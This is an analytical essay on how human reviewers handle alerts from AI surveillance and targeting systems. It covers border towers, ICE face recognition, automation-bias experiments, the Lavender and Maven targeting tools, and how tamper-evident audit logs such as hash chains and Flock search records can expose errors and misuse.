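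Checks that each take little time can still overwhelm an agency when there are many of them. The Integrated Surveillance Intelligence System, a US network of border cameras, ground sensors and databases, began in 1997. The DHS inspector general later found that it led to few arrests for the number of detections and caused "needless investigations of legitimate activity", as EFF recounts. Staff spent valuable time studying video and chasing sensor alerts. Some of the detections that led to no arrest were probably real crossers who got away, so the low arrest rate overstates the number of false alarms. But the needless investigations did result from false alarms, and they took hours that agents could have spent on real crossings.

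The argument fails when the second look is itself a stop, a search or a detention. If each of the airport's 5,000 false alarms led to an hour by the roadside like Schott's, innocent people would lose about 56 hours for every target found. Some would lose much more:

- Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who drove parcels from immigrant families in South Carolina to Mexico, was stopped in Texas in February 2025 at Border Patrol's request. The search found no contraband, but police arrested him over several thousand dollars in cash, which his employer said was customers' payments. Prosecutors brought no charges. The employer estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees.
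- Jesus Gutiérrez, a 23-year-old US citizen, was walking home from a Chicago gym when immigration agents handcuffed him and drove him around for about an hour. He stayed indoors for days afterwards.
- The Oregon petitioner in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, a case that Manning brought, spent several days in custody after ICE moved her to another state. In February 2026 the judge barred warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless agents first assess whether the person is likely to escape. The order concerned arrests, not the accuracy of face recognition.
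- A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false face match, according to McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. This was a North Dakota police case, not an immigration one. Her lawsuit alleges that police had no evidence to corroborate the match.

Gutierrez Lugo's case also shows that a follow-up search can produce its own false alarm. The officers were looking for contraband and found cash, which became a new ground for suspicion. If police search thousands of innocent people, some will be carrying something that looks odd.

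Jesus Gutiérrez's case partly supports the defenders. Agents ignored his protests that he was a citizen until a face scan convinced them. The scan served as a second check and corrected a human mistake, but only after he was in handcuffs.

Human review of a match is useful only if it can overturn it. ICE told lawmakers that a match in its Mobile Fortify app is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. Common Dreams reported that Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said officers may ignore even a birth certificate if the app identifies someone as an alien. Under such a rule, the best evidence of a false match can't correct it, so the result is the same as when a reviewer rubber-stamps alerts.

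An agency's response to an alert should therefore depend on the alert's precision. A 1.8 percent chance that an alert is correct may justify spending ten minutes checking records that the agency already lawfully holds. It doesn't justify stopping someone's car, let alone handcuffing them. An alert that is wrong 98 times in 100 is very weak evidence under Macnish's test of prior evidence.

### When a false alarm stays on file

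Agencies often keep the data from a false alarm after an officer clears it, although the defenders also assume that the matter ends there. People can't decline a Mobile Fortify scan, and DHS stores the photos for 15 years, including those of US citizens, according to an internal document described in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse to Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. CBP keeps even photos that matched nobody, according to DHS papers quoted by the ACLU of Maine. Those photos go into the Automated Targeting System, which supports the department's watchlists.

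Records also move between agencies. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, reports that court records from Maine show how ICE's data on a person can feed CBP's screening at the border. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, warn that agencies can combine and share data from one encounter and use it later for other purposes. An error could spread this way, but these sources don't show how often it does.

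A stored alert is more dangerous than a stored photo, which isn't an error in itself and might even help someone prove that a match was wrong. Suppose the airport's 5,000 wrongly flagged travellers fly again. If the system kept no record of the first alert and its errors were random, it would flag about 25 of them again. If it treated the old alert as a sign of risk and became 20 times as likely to flag them, it would flag about 500.

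An officer who sees two alerts may also take them for two independent pieces of evidence. If they were independent, the second would raise the chance that the traveller was a target from 1.8 percent to about 76 percent. But if the second system sent its alert only because it had received the first, the chance would still be 1.8 percent, and the officer's screen could look the same in both cases.

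To prevent this, an agency could attach the source and outcome to every alert it shares. When an officer clears someone, the correction should go to every database that received the alert, and the cleared alert should not count as a reason for suspicion on the person's next trip.

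## Human review of alerts at borders and in military targeting

A human reviewer can clear a false alarm only after noticing that it is false. DHS exempted one of CBP's border tools from extra safeguards because an agent reviews its output, and armed forces that use AI to find targets answer critics by pointing to the people who approve the strikes. But reviewers may see only the machine's output and have only a few seconds to check it. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warned that adding a person to an automated decision doesn't by itself improve outcomes, and that nobody should use that person to deflect accountability for the system.

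### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a tower's software labels the woman in the desert valley as a person with a rifle, when she is carrying a walking pole. To correct the label, the agent who receives the alert needs:

- enough time to look at the images
- information that didn't come from the software, such as a second camera or a call from a rancher who knows her
- the skill to tell a pole from a rifle in a grainy picture
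- the authority to dismiss the alert without getting into trouble
- knowledge of the system's weak points, for example that it often mistakes poles for rifles at dusk.

As alerts multiply, reviewers have less time, independent information and skill to apply to each one. Time runs short first, which also limits independent information, because finding a second camera angle takes longer than glancing at the picture already on the screen. Skill declines when the agency adds new staff or keeps experienced staff on for longer shifts. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, suggest treating judgment as a finite resource, which fits the fatigue reviewers face late in a night shift.

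As alerts increase, agents also have less practical authority to dismiss them, even if the rules stay the same. Each dismissal is another chance of being the person who let a smuggler through. Agents learn a system's weak points by hearing how earlier alerts turned out, but patrols rushing to the next alert have little time to report back.

A reviewer who handles alerts one at a time can also miss a pattern of errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, uses the example of software that scores job applicants. It distinguishes checking one applicant's score from checking whether the software treats whole groups properly, and warns that failures may go unnoticed when there are many applicants and little time. Similarly, 20 border agents could each dismiss one false alert about a walking pole without any of them learning that the software makes this mistake repeatedly.

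### Seconds per alert

A reviewer who spends half of an eight-hour shift answering radios and writing reports has 14,400 of its 28,800 seconds left for alerts. The last column of this hypothetical table gives the results if only 57 percent of posts are filled and those staff share all the alerts.

| Alerts per reviewer at full staffing | Seconds per alert | Seconds per alert at 57% staffing |
|---|---|---|
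| 60 | 240 | 137 |
| 300 | 48 | 27 |
| 600 | 24 | 14 |
| 1,200 | 12 | 7 |

An agent who has four minutes to review an alert can replay the track and try another camera, but 14 seconds is only enough time to look at one picture and press a button.

Even these averages overstate the time a reviewer has for each alert, because alerts come in bunches. If 40 arrive within ten minutes, the reviewer has 15 seconds for each, even on a night with only 60 in total.

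Large screening programmes have the same problem. Wernick and colleagues calculated 140,000 manual checks a day for EU passenger records. At ten minutes a check, this would occupy about 2,900 people for full eight-hour shifts.

An agency with too many alerts can hire more reviewers, raise the threshold for sending an alert, or let reviewers spend less time on each one. Hiring costs money, and a higher threshold means more missed detections that somebody has to defend. The third option requires no decision, so it is the most likely outcome unless the agency sets a minimum review time.

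### Unfilled posts on the northern border

The 57 percent in the table is the actual staffing rate for camera and sensor specialists in the Border Patrol's Swanton sector, as reported in GAO's February 2026 audit. Swanton had the worst shortage on the northern border and by far the largest increase in work, with apprehensions rising from 1,563 in 2019 to 19,773 in 2024.

Better pay hasn't solved the staffing problem. Border Patrol created the specialist job in 2018 to replace a lower-grade one that it struggled to fill. On the northern border, it had filled 84 percent of the old posts that year, compared with 77 percent of the new ones in 2024. Officials in three sectors told GAO that understaffed communications centres monitor less of the surveillance equipment. Officials also said that specialists leave for better-paid government jobs nearby. The senior official in charge of workforce planning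 expected the specialists to leave and had no plan to improve recruitment or retention. When specialists leave, Border Patrol loses whatever they have learned about which alerts to distrust.

*Northern Border Security* (MacLeod, 2026), GAO's June testimony to Congress, reported that DHS expected to complete new hiring measures by January 2027 and that Border Patrol would study a retention bonus. Congress had just provided $9.55 billion to hire, pay, train and equip Border Patrol agents and support staff, so a lack of money is no longer a convincing excuse.

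Someone has to check each alert from an autonomous tower, although Border Patrol could argue that the towers need fewer people because nobody has to watch them continuously. According to MacLeod, about 60 percent of the ground sensors on the northern border also send photos or video to agents and communications centres, which adds to the same specialists' work.

### Do people follow wrong advice?

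*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even in the face of contradictory information. In a mild case, an agent carelessly accepts an alert without opening the image, and more time or stricter supervision might help. In a severe case, the agent opens the image, sees a walking pole and still reports a rifle because they trust the machine over their own eyes, and more time may make no difference. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject automated advice that is better than their own judgment.

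Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was randomly correct or incorrect, and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

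Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, people who knew the least about AI switched in about 20 percent of cases, those with a moderate background in 25 percent, and those with the most in 16 percent. This suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make people too trusting.

However, switching isn't always a mistake, since some people changed a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, which is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

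### The West Point repeat

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original study. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group.

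Those percentages appear to count all trials with AI advice, including the ones where the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the paper's statistical model estimates rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets were also much better at the task, with practice scores of 77 percent against the public's 52 percent, but the difference in rates remained after the researchers controlled for those scores.

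The cadets did no better on algorithm aversion, rejecting correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, compared with 45.1 percent for the public, Kahn and colleagues report. These figures seem to include people who had already given the right answer, so they may overstate how often people rejected advice that would have corrected a mistake. About 260 of the cadets' 516 trials should have included correct advice, and cadets kept their answer in 229 of them. Based on their accuracy in practice, they would already have been right in about 200. That leaves perhaps 30 trials in which a cadet kept a wrong answer despite correct advice, not far from the 20 in which a cadet switched to a wrong one.

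The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively" tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as well-calibrated trust, and outside a laboratory a good test record is usually evidence of reliability. But in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was correct. A supplier that exaggerated its testing could probably have won the cadets' trust just as easily.

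There are other reasons to be careful about applying the result to a real operations room:

- Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a border agent usually sees the alert first and may never form an independent view.
- The experiment didn't test errors of omission, in which people do nothing because no alert arrived. At the border, these include the groups of people whom software labels as cattle.
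- Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".
- People may take more care when researchers are watching. A reader of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) raised this doubt about another study, in which soldiers reportedly grew more sceptical of AI advice as the stakes rose.

The study is still encouraging, because it suggests that training may reduce automation bias. But it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of who goes to West Point.

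Better software can make reviewers less alert. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. More accurate software can still be the better choice for agencies. If a system is wrong 10 percent of the time and reviewers catch 80 percent of its errors, 2 percent of the final decisions are wrong. If it is wrong 1 percent of the time and reviewers catch only 30 percent of its errors, 0.7 percent are wrong. The second system is safer overall, but when it is wrong about someone, the reviewer is much less likely to notice.

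### Can reviewers prevent discrimination?

The European Commission's research centre tested whether reviewers would correct a system after learning about its bias. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. They then trained software to predict who would perform well. One version used each person's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" version left out the last two.

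Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring them or lending them money. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair version of the software and a third had the version that used gender and nationality. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed well. The researchers told the last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much each characteristic had counted.

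The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory version as the fair one, and their review didn't prevent the discrimination. The fair version reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because some people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. Human reviewers can therefore fail to stop a machine's bias and also add their own.

This result is more troubling than the same result under time pressure would be, because these reviewers had information about each applicant, were completely free to refuse the system's advice and had been explicitly warned about its weak point. But they had no good reason to act on the warning. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. The discriminatory version was also more accurate on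 the researchers' data (about 92 percent, compared with 85 percent), so refusing its advice could have cost participants money.

Deciding whether to detain someone is very different from choosing a borrower in an online experiment, but an immigration officer may have even less reason to overrule a match, especially when the agency calls it "definitive", as ICE did with Mobile Fortify. In its summary of the research, the European Commission (2025) recommends giving reviewers guidelines on when to override AI and access to data on their own performance. For example, an agency could show an officer that they accept 98 percent of matches for one nationality and 80 percent for another. A supervisor could use that difference to decide which cases to re-examine, though it wouldn't prove bias, because the matches might differ in quality.

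### Lavender and the 20-second check

In war, a poor review can lead to an air strike. The most disputed example is Lavender, which Israeli military intelligence developed to identify militants in Gaza. The Israeli magazine *+972*, which revealed the system in April 2024, reported that it combined surveillance data to score people there from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) summarises investigative reports about Lavender. Its indicators included changing phones and addresses every few months, which many civilians also do during a war. The system reportedly had an error rate of 10 percent. According to the reports, analysts under pressure to meet performance standards spent only 20 seconds on a target, checking whether the person was male.

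According to the study of soldiers' scepticism, which the same reader quoted at Schneier on Security, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks. With a 10 percent error rate, about 3,700 of them would have been mistakes, although being listed did not necessarily mean being attacked. Reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, at 20 seconds each, and more than 4,600 shifts at an hour each.

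Checking the sex of each person on a target list would correct very few errors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people are listed by mistake, and ten of those are women. Removing those ten leaves 90 errors among 990 names, so the error rate falls only from 10 percent to 9.1 percent. The analyst learns nothing from the check about whether the men belong to an armed group.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said its systems are tools that help analysts cross-check intelligence, and that analysts verify whether each target complies with international law and the military's own directives. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, consider the early reports of checks lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". They say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

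The dispute is hard to settle without the military's own records of what analysts checked. Under the later account, the problem still exists but lies higher in the chain of command. If commanders accept a low level of confidence, a careful analyst who applies their rules will approve bad targets. This would be a policy failure rather than automation bias, and more training for analysts wouldn't fix it. Sania and colleagues note unconfirmed claims that Israel no longer uses Lavender.

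### What the US uses Maven for

The US military's Maven Smart System analyses images and combines data from many sources to help staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that about 20 people using it in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short period.

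Such speed could make targeting safer. If a target that once took ten hours to prepare now takes ten minutes, a commander can spend one of the saved hours on an independent check and still finish much sooner. But commanders can also use all the saved time to attack more targets, and each may then get less scrutiny than before. The Maven figures cover speed and staffing, not how many errors reviewers caught, so they don't show whether commanders used the time for checks or for more attacks.

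A targeting staff of 20 is easier to train and coordinate than one of 2,000, but it has fewer people who might remember that a building on the target list has become a clinic. An army that cuts its staff this far should keep some analysts whose only job is to look for reasons not to attack.

### The duty to verify a target

The main treaty rules on precautions in attack are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. People who plan an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and must treat a person as a civilian if in doubt. They must choose weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians, and warn civilians in advance where circumstances allow. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military, or if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Neither Israel nor the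 United States has joined the protocol, but its basic duties of precaution are widely accepted as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a soldier under fire is required to check less than staff planning a strike for the next day. AI can make more checks feasible, for example by searching a month of footage of a building in a minute. An army that has this tool and time to use it can no longer justify skipping the search because it would take too long.

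When a rocket crew is about to fire, military planners can convincingly argue that delay also kills people. The argument is much less convincing when the target is a suspected militant whom the army could safely watch for another day. If the software produces names faster than analysts can verify them, the army has created its own shortage of time and can end it by attacking fewer people, so a backlog of unchecked names is a poor excuse for a 20-second review.

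Verification also involves moral judgment, not only correcting software errors. Wood and Rebera point out that a system may correctly identify an enemy fighter whom soldiers may lawfully attack, but fail to detect a moral reason to hold fire. An analyst who only confirms the label hasn't considered whether such a reason exists.

### Should people overrule the machine at all?

The best argument for relying more on automation is that people make terrible mistakes without it. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. But in 2003, errors in the Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three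 people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

A simple calculation shows when a reviewer is likely to help. Suppose a system correctly tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones 95 percent of the time, and a reviewer does so 77 percent of the time, as the cadets did in practice. If their errors are unrelated, the system is right in about 85 percent of the cases where they disagree. A reviewer who always trusted their own judgment would lower accuracy from 95 to 77 percent. But if a second camera raises the reviewer's accuracy to 99 percent, the reviewer is right in about 84 percent of disagreements.

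Reviewers' authority to refuse is therefore most useful when they also have independent information. Without it, a reviewer who disagrees with the system should usually look again and delay any harmful action, because neither the reviewer's hunch nor the system's label is good enough to act on. A border agent can often wait for a drone or a patrol to get closer, but a ship's crew that believes it is under attack may not be able to wait, so crews need to learn the system's weak points before they go to sea.

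Another option is to have people review only the cases where the AI is unsure. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested combinations of people and AI in an online fact-checking experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's predictions.

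This would save much time at a border tower, where most moving objects may be obvious cattle. But software can be confident and wrong, as when it labels a group of people as cattle, so an agency that adopts this policy should still send reviewers a random sample of the confident cases. It shouldn't automate decisions to detain or attack someone because of a fact-checking experiment, where mistakes do far less harm.

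### Showing the reviewer what the system doesn't know

Interfaces can help reviewers spend their limited time on uncertain cases. In the submarine scenario from *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, the software gives a whaling ship a score of 28 percent for "training ship", a mostly civilian type, and 20 percent for "patrol boat", a military one. It warns the officer that the classification is uncertain instead of reporting only the higher score. The screen also explains that mistaking a military ship for a civilian one could endanger the submarine, while the opposite mistake could harm civilians. The officer zooms in, recognises the harpoon and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

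In a second scenario, an airborne sensor detects a group moving towards a military camp. The software classifies them as people with high confidence but can't determine whether they are playing or running, and lists digging as a possibility. The officer turns a ground camera towards them and sees children at play. The system then recommends asking the local police to lead them away. The camera helps the officer more than the uncertainty display does, because it provides new information. The officer can also use radio reports that the system never receives, act before the system makes a recommendation, or wait.

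The system tells the guards to stand by before the officer looks at the camera. This is harmless if they just wait, but an alert can put armed guards on edge before anyone has checked it.

Both invented scenarios assume that the display works and the officer responds sensibly. In practice, the scores would need to be well calibrated, so that if a system labels 1,000 ships with 80 percent confidence, about 800 of the labels are correct. A poorly calibrated system could give the wrong label a score of 95 percent and never trigger the warning, just as face recognition can return a confident match from a tiny, blurred image. If the warning appears for every third ship, officers will soon click through it without reading.

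An agency can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the material they review. Airport security services already do this when they add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. A border agency could mix known false alerts into the normal stream and count how many its agents reject. It could also show them recordings of people whom the software had labelled as animals. Armed forces should run these tests in exercises, since a planted error in a live targeting system could kill someone. If reviewers miss 60 of 200 planted errors, their review is a weak safeguard, and the agency shouldn't cite it as a reason to drop other safeguards.

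## What an audit trail must record and who can read it

An audit trail is a record, made at the time, of what the system detected, inferred and passed on, and what people then did. An agency needs one to find out why nobody responded to a particular man on a particular night, because planted errors only measure how well reviewers perform on average. The footage from a border tower is usually gone after 30 days, so a later inquiry depends heavily on what else the system and its operators recorded.

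### The record one alert should leave

Suppose the tower in the desert valley sends an alert about the woman walking north, and an agent dismisses it. A complete record would have ten parts:

| Part | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Radar contact at 02:11, alert at 02:14 | Whether the system was slow |
| Sensor condition | Radar working, camera lens dusty | Whether the equipment was at fault |
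| Software version | Version installed nine days earlier | Whether an update introduced an error |
| Scores | Person 55%, animal 41%, other 4% | How close the software came to another label |
| Threshold | Alert if "person" reaches 50% | Whether another setting would have changed the result |
| Label | Person | What the software concluded |
| Message sent | Location and two images, to one workstation | What the agent could have known |
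| Reviewer's decision | Dismissed at 02:17, one image open for nine seconds | Whether anyone really checked |
| Action | None, with the nearest free patrol 25 minutes away | Whether a shortage of agents played a part |
| Outcome | Unknown, to be updated if anyone finds her | Whether the alert was correct |

The scores and the threshold are easy to leave out because agents don't need them during a shift, but they show how to fix a missed detection. If the software gave a woman a score of 49 percent for "person", a slightly lower threshold would have produced an alert. If it gave her 2 percent, the software needs retraining.

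An audit trail needs to record whether and for how long a reviewer viewed the evidence, as well as the decision. Anduril told Privacy International (2019) that operators can either dismiss an alert or view the image feed to decide whether to respond. An entry that reads "dismissed" could therefore mean that the agent studied the image for two minutes or never opened it. Recording when analysts opened and closed each file would also help to settle the dispute about Lavender.

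*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that most logs focus on technical events such as inputs, outputs and errors, while many serious failures come from people misunderstanding who does what. For example, if two agents each believed the other had sent a patrol, every technical entry would be correct, but the log wouldn't show why nobody went.

The Border Patrol has been familiar with these ideas since at least 2014, when its review of truck-mounted radars and cameras recommended that future systems let staff extract "actual performance, operational, and environmental data", according to GAO's *Southwest Border Security* (2017).

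### What a log of alerts leaves out

In the earlier hypothetical month, the tower sent 75 alerts, of which 45 were correct. A perfect log of those alerts would give the tower's precision, 60 percent, but not its detection rate, because the log would be the same whether the tower had missed five people or 500. If the software labeled people as cattle and sent no alert, for example, the log would not record the error.

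The tower should also log objects it tracked but did not report. It should record a brief signal every minute to show that it is working, because otherwise the log would look the same whether the night was quiet or the radar had failed.

The agency can then keep a random sample of the objects the tower didn't flag as people. Suppose the tower tracks 2,000 objects in a month that it labels as animals or leaves unlabelled. The agency saves images of 200 of them, chosen at random, and shows the images to reviewers who don't know the software's label. If the reviewers find six people, or 3 percent, about 60 of the 2,000 were probably people. If the tower correctly reported another 140 people that month, its detection rate was about 70 percent.

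With only six cases to go on, the true number of missed people could be from about 25 to 130, which means a detection rate between about 52 and 85 percent. Even that range is far more than anyone outside CBP now knows about its towers, and several months of samples would narrow it.

A sample of tracks can include only people the radar picked up. To find the others, the agency has to sample stretches of time, which is harder because so few minutes show them. A month has 43,200 minutes. If people the radar missed are visible in 40 of them, a random sample of 1,000 minutes has about a 40 percent chance of containing none. Sampling more heavily from hot afternoons and known routes makes sense, with each minute weighted afterwards to correct for its chance of selection. A minute with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten minutes, and one with a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100.

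A tower that turns its camera only where the radar directs it may have no picture of someone the radar missed. CBP's privacy document, as EFF quotes it, describes imagery "stored as an individual event", which suggests there may be little imagery from between events to sample. A camera that swept the valley at random times would fix this. Someone outside the agency should choose the times, because the agency could pick easy ones.

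### How to make later changes visible

An agency may be tempted to alter its log after a death. If the log is tamper-evident, an outsider can detect the changes, though the agency can still make them.

A hash chain relies on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from any text or image. The same input always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change produces a different one. For each entry in the chain, the computer calculates a hash from the new event and the previous entry's hash, so every hash depends on all the entries before it.

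Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, whose hashes are usually written as 64 characters. A toy version represents each event as its time followed by one digit: 1 for an alert, 2 for a dismissal, 3 for a patrol sent and 4 for a lost track. It then adds the previous hash (0 for the first entry), multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits as the new hash.

| Entry | Event | Calculation | Hash |
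|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14, tower sends alert | (0 + 2141) × 37 = 79,217 | 217 |
| 2 | 02:17, agent dismisses it | (217 + 2172) × 37 = 88,393 | 393 |
| 3 | 02:50, tower loses track | (393 + 2504) × 37 = 107,189 | 189 |

Now suppose a supervisor changes the second entry to show that the agent sent a patrol. The event becomes 2173 and its hash becomes 430, which doesn't match the stored 393. The supervisor can hide the mismatch by recalculating every later hash, so that the third becomes 558. A reader who has only the log then can't tell that anyone altered it. But a court clerk who received the hash 189 that morning can see that the log has changed.

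The protection depends on an outsider holding a recent hash. If the agency sends one every hour, a dishonest supervisor has at most an hour to rewrite an entry without being detected. The toy version is too weak for real use because it has only 1,000 possible hashes, so a forger could soon find a false event that produces the right one. There is no publicly known practical way to do this for SHA-256.

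A hash reveals almost nothing about the event behind it, especially if the computer adds a random number to each entry so that nobody can guess the contents. An army could deposit a hash with a parliamentary committee every day without disclosing its targets, so military secrecy is a poor reason not to keep a tamper-evident log. An agency can also delete an image and keep its hash in the log without breaking the chain.

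However, a hash chain can't prove that the system logged every event or that the original entries were true. The chain will still pass verification if the software mistook the woman for a cow and recorded nothing, or if an agent wrongly typed "animal" without opening the image. Finding either problem requires separate evidence, such as the radar's track count, the position records of patrol vehicles or a sample of footage.

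### Border Patrol's records of what led to arrests

Border Patrol has produced bad data without anyone tampering with it. Its agents record "asset assists", cases in which a tower, sensor, dog team or other asset contributed to an arrest or seizure. After GAO found the data incomplete, Border Patrol told agents in June 2014 that they had to fill in this field.

GAO then examined the entries from October 2014 to May 2017. Agents in the Rio Grande Valley sector in south Texas had credited Integrated Fixed Towers with nearly 500 assists between June and September 2016, although the sector had no such towers. GAO told headquarters, which promised in December 2016 to raise the matter with the sector, but the sector's agents kept recording tower assists until at least May 2017.

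In Arizona, one station entered its towers as "other" although headquarters wanted them counted as Integrated Fixed Towers. In the last seven months of the data, "other" made up nearly 16 percent of the assists in the Tucson sector and 23 percent in the Rio Grande Valley. Officials suggested that some agents didn't understand the task or hurried through it to get on with their work.

The agents had little reason to take more care. The only reason their training slides gave for collecting the data was that the chief of the Border Patrol required it. In June 2017 officials told GAO that they used the data only to answer requests from outside the agency, so it did not affect budgets or plans for new towers. Records are unlikely to stay accurate if nobody relies on them enough to be inconvenienced by errors.

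DHS accepted GAO's recommendation and promised better training, including a video, by February 2018. But according to *Media Monitor*, agents told MIT Technology Review in 2026 that documenting when technology leads to an arrest was still a low priority.

Software could fill in much of this record automatically. If an alert and the patrol it prompts share a number, linking them to an arrest no longer depends on an agent's memory at the end of a shift. In 2017 Border Patrol demonstrated a system meant to connect agents' actions, such as spotting someone on camera, with results, but it was at an early stage and officials weren't yet using it for such analysis. Even a perfect record of assists would count only the towers' successes and omit the people who died near them.

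### What the Flock search logs revealed

The search logs of Flock Safety, which runs a network of licence-plate cameras, are an audit trail that outsiders have read. Rankin and Lauer (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, that thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search the network. Officers must give a reason for each search.

Researchers used a public records request to obtain camera search logs from the police in Danville, Illinois. The logs included searches by departments across the country, because a nationwide search also covers Danville's cameras. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, published in May 2025, reported more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. Officers had typed reasons such as "immigration",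 "ICE" and "illegal immigration". ICE had no formal contract with Flock, the camera company, at the time, so its use of the cameras didn't appear in any agreement that a city council could have read.

Other discoveries followed:

- 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* used data from three police departments to show that CBP searched the network regularly. One department hadn't understood that it was sharing its data with CBP, and Flock paused its federal pilot programmes.
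- Police in Berkeley, California, audited their own logs in July 2025 and found that outside agencies had searched the city's data with the terms "ICE" and "CBP", according to the City of Berkeley (2026).
- In August 2025 an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had broken state law by giving CBP access to Illinois data.

These findings depended on officers entering candid reasons in the logs, and some officers probably never expected a stranger to read them. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* reports that, after the logs became public, a police intelligence centre near Houston advised officers to "be as vague as permissible". Publishing an audit trail can therefore make later entries less informative.

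The police also had a legitimate grievance. Several departments released logs without removing the licence plates. According to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*, a website called HaveIBeenFlocked.com made more than 2.3 million plates from these files searchable, and the releases exposed many active investigations. A driver whom police had searched for by mistake could lose privacy again through the release of logs meant to protect people from misuse.

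Flock responded by doing more than hiding plates from the public. *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, by van Pelt, quotes a December 2025 email in which a company executive announced that network audits would omit the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle description and the reason the officer typed. The executive said this was to protect officers and active investigations. Van Pelt, who runs HaveIBeenFlocked and is a fierce critic of the company, writes that the change also seemed to affect existing records. If so, a department can't use its network log to see whether an outside officer has searched for the same car repeatedly.

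HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* also reports that Flock doesn't log searches that its software flags as problematic and that officers now choose their reason from a menu. If the report is accurate, a hash chain would fail to catch the unlogged searches. An officer could try a forbidden reason, receive a refusal and select another, and the log would show only the acceptable one.

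A better way to protect people in the logs is to replace each name and plate with a code, so that a reader can see repeated searches by one person without learning who made them. Flock's public logs already do this for officers on some police websites, according to HaveIBeenFlocked's *How to Request Audit Logs*. The codes for plates need a secret key, which an outside auditor could hold. With an ordinary hash, a computer could quickly hash every possible plate and look for a match.

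Having access to the logs doesn't mean anyone will read them. Van Pelt estimates that a town reviewing nationwide searches would have to check about 150,000 a week. At ten seconds each, this would take around 417 hours, or a full working week for ten people. Many searches went through with only "inv" or "sus" as the stated reason.

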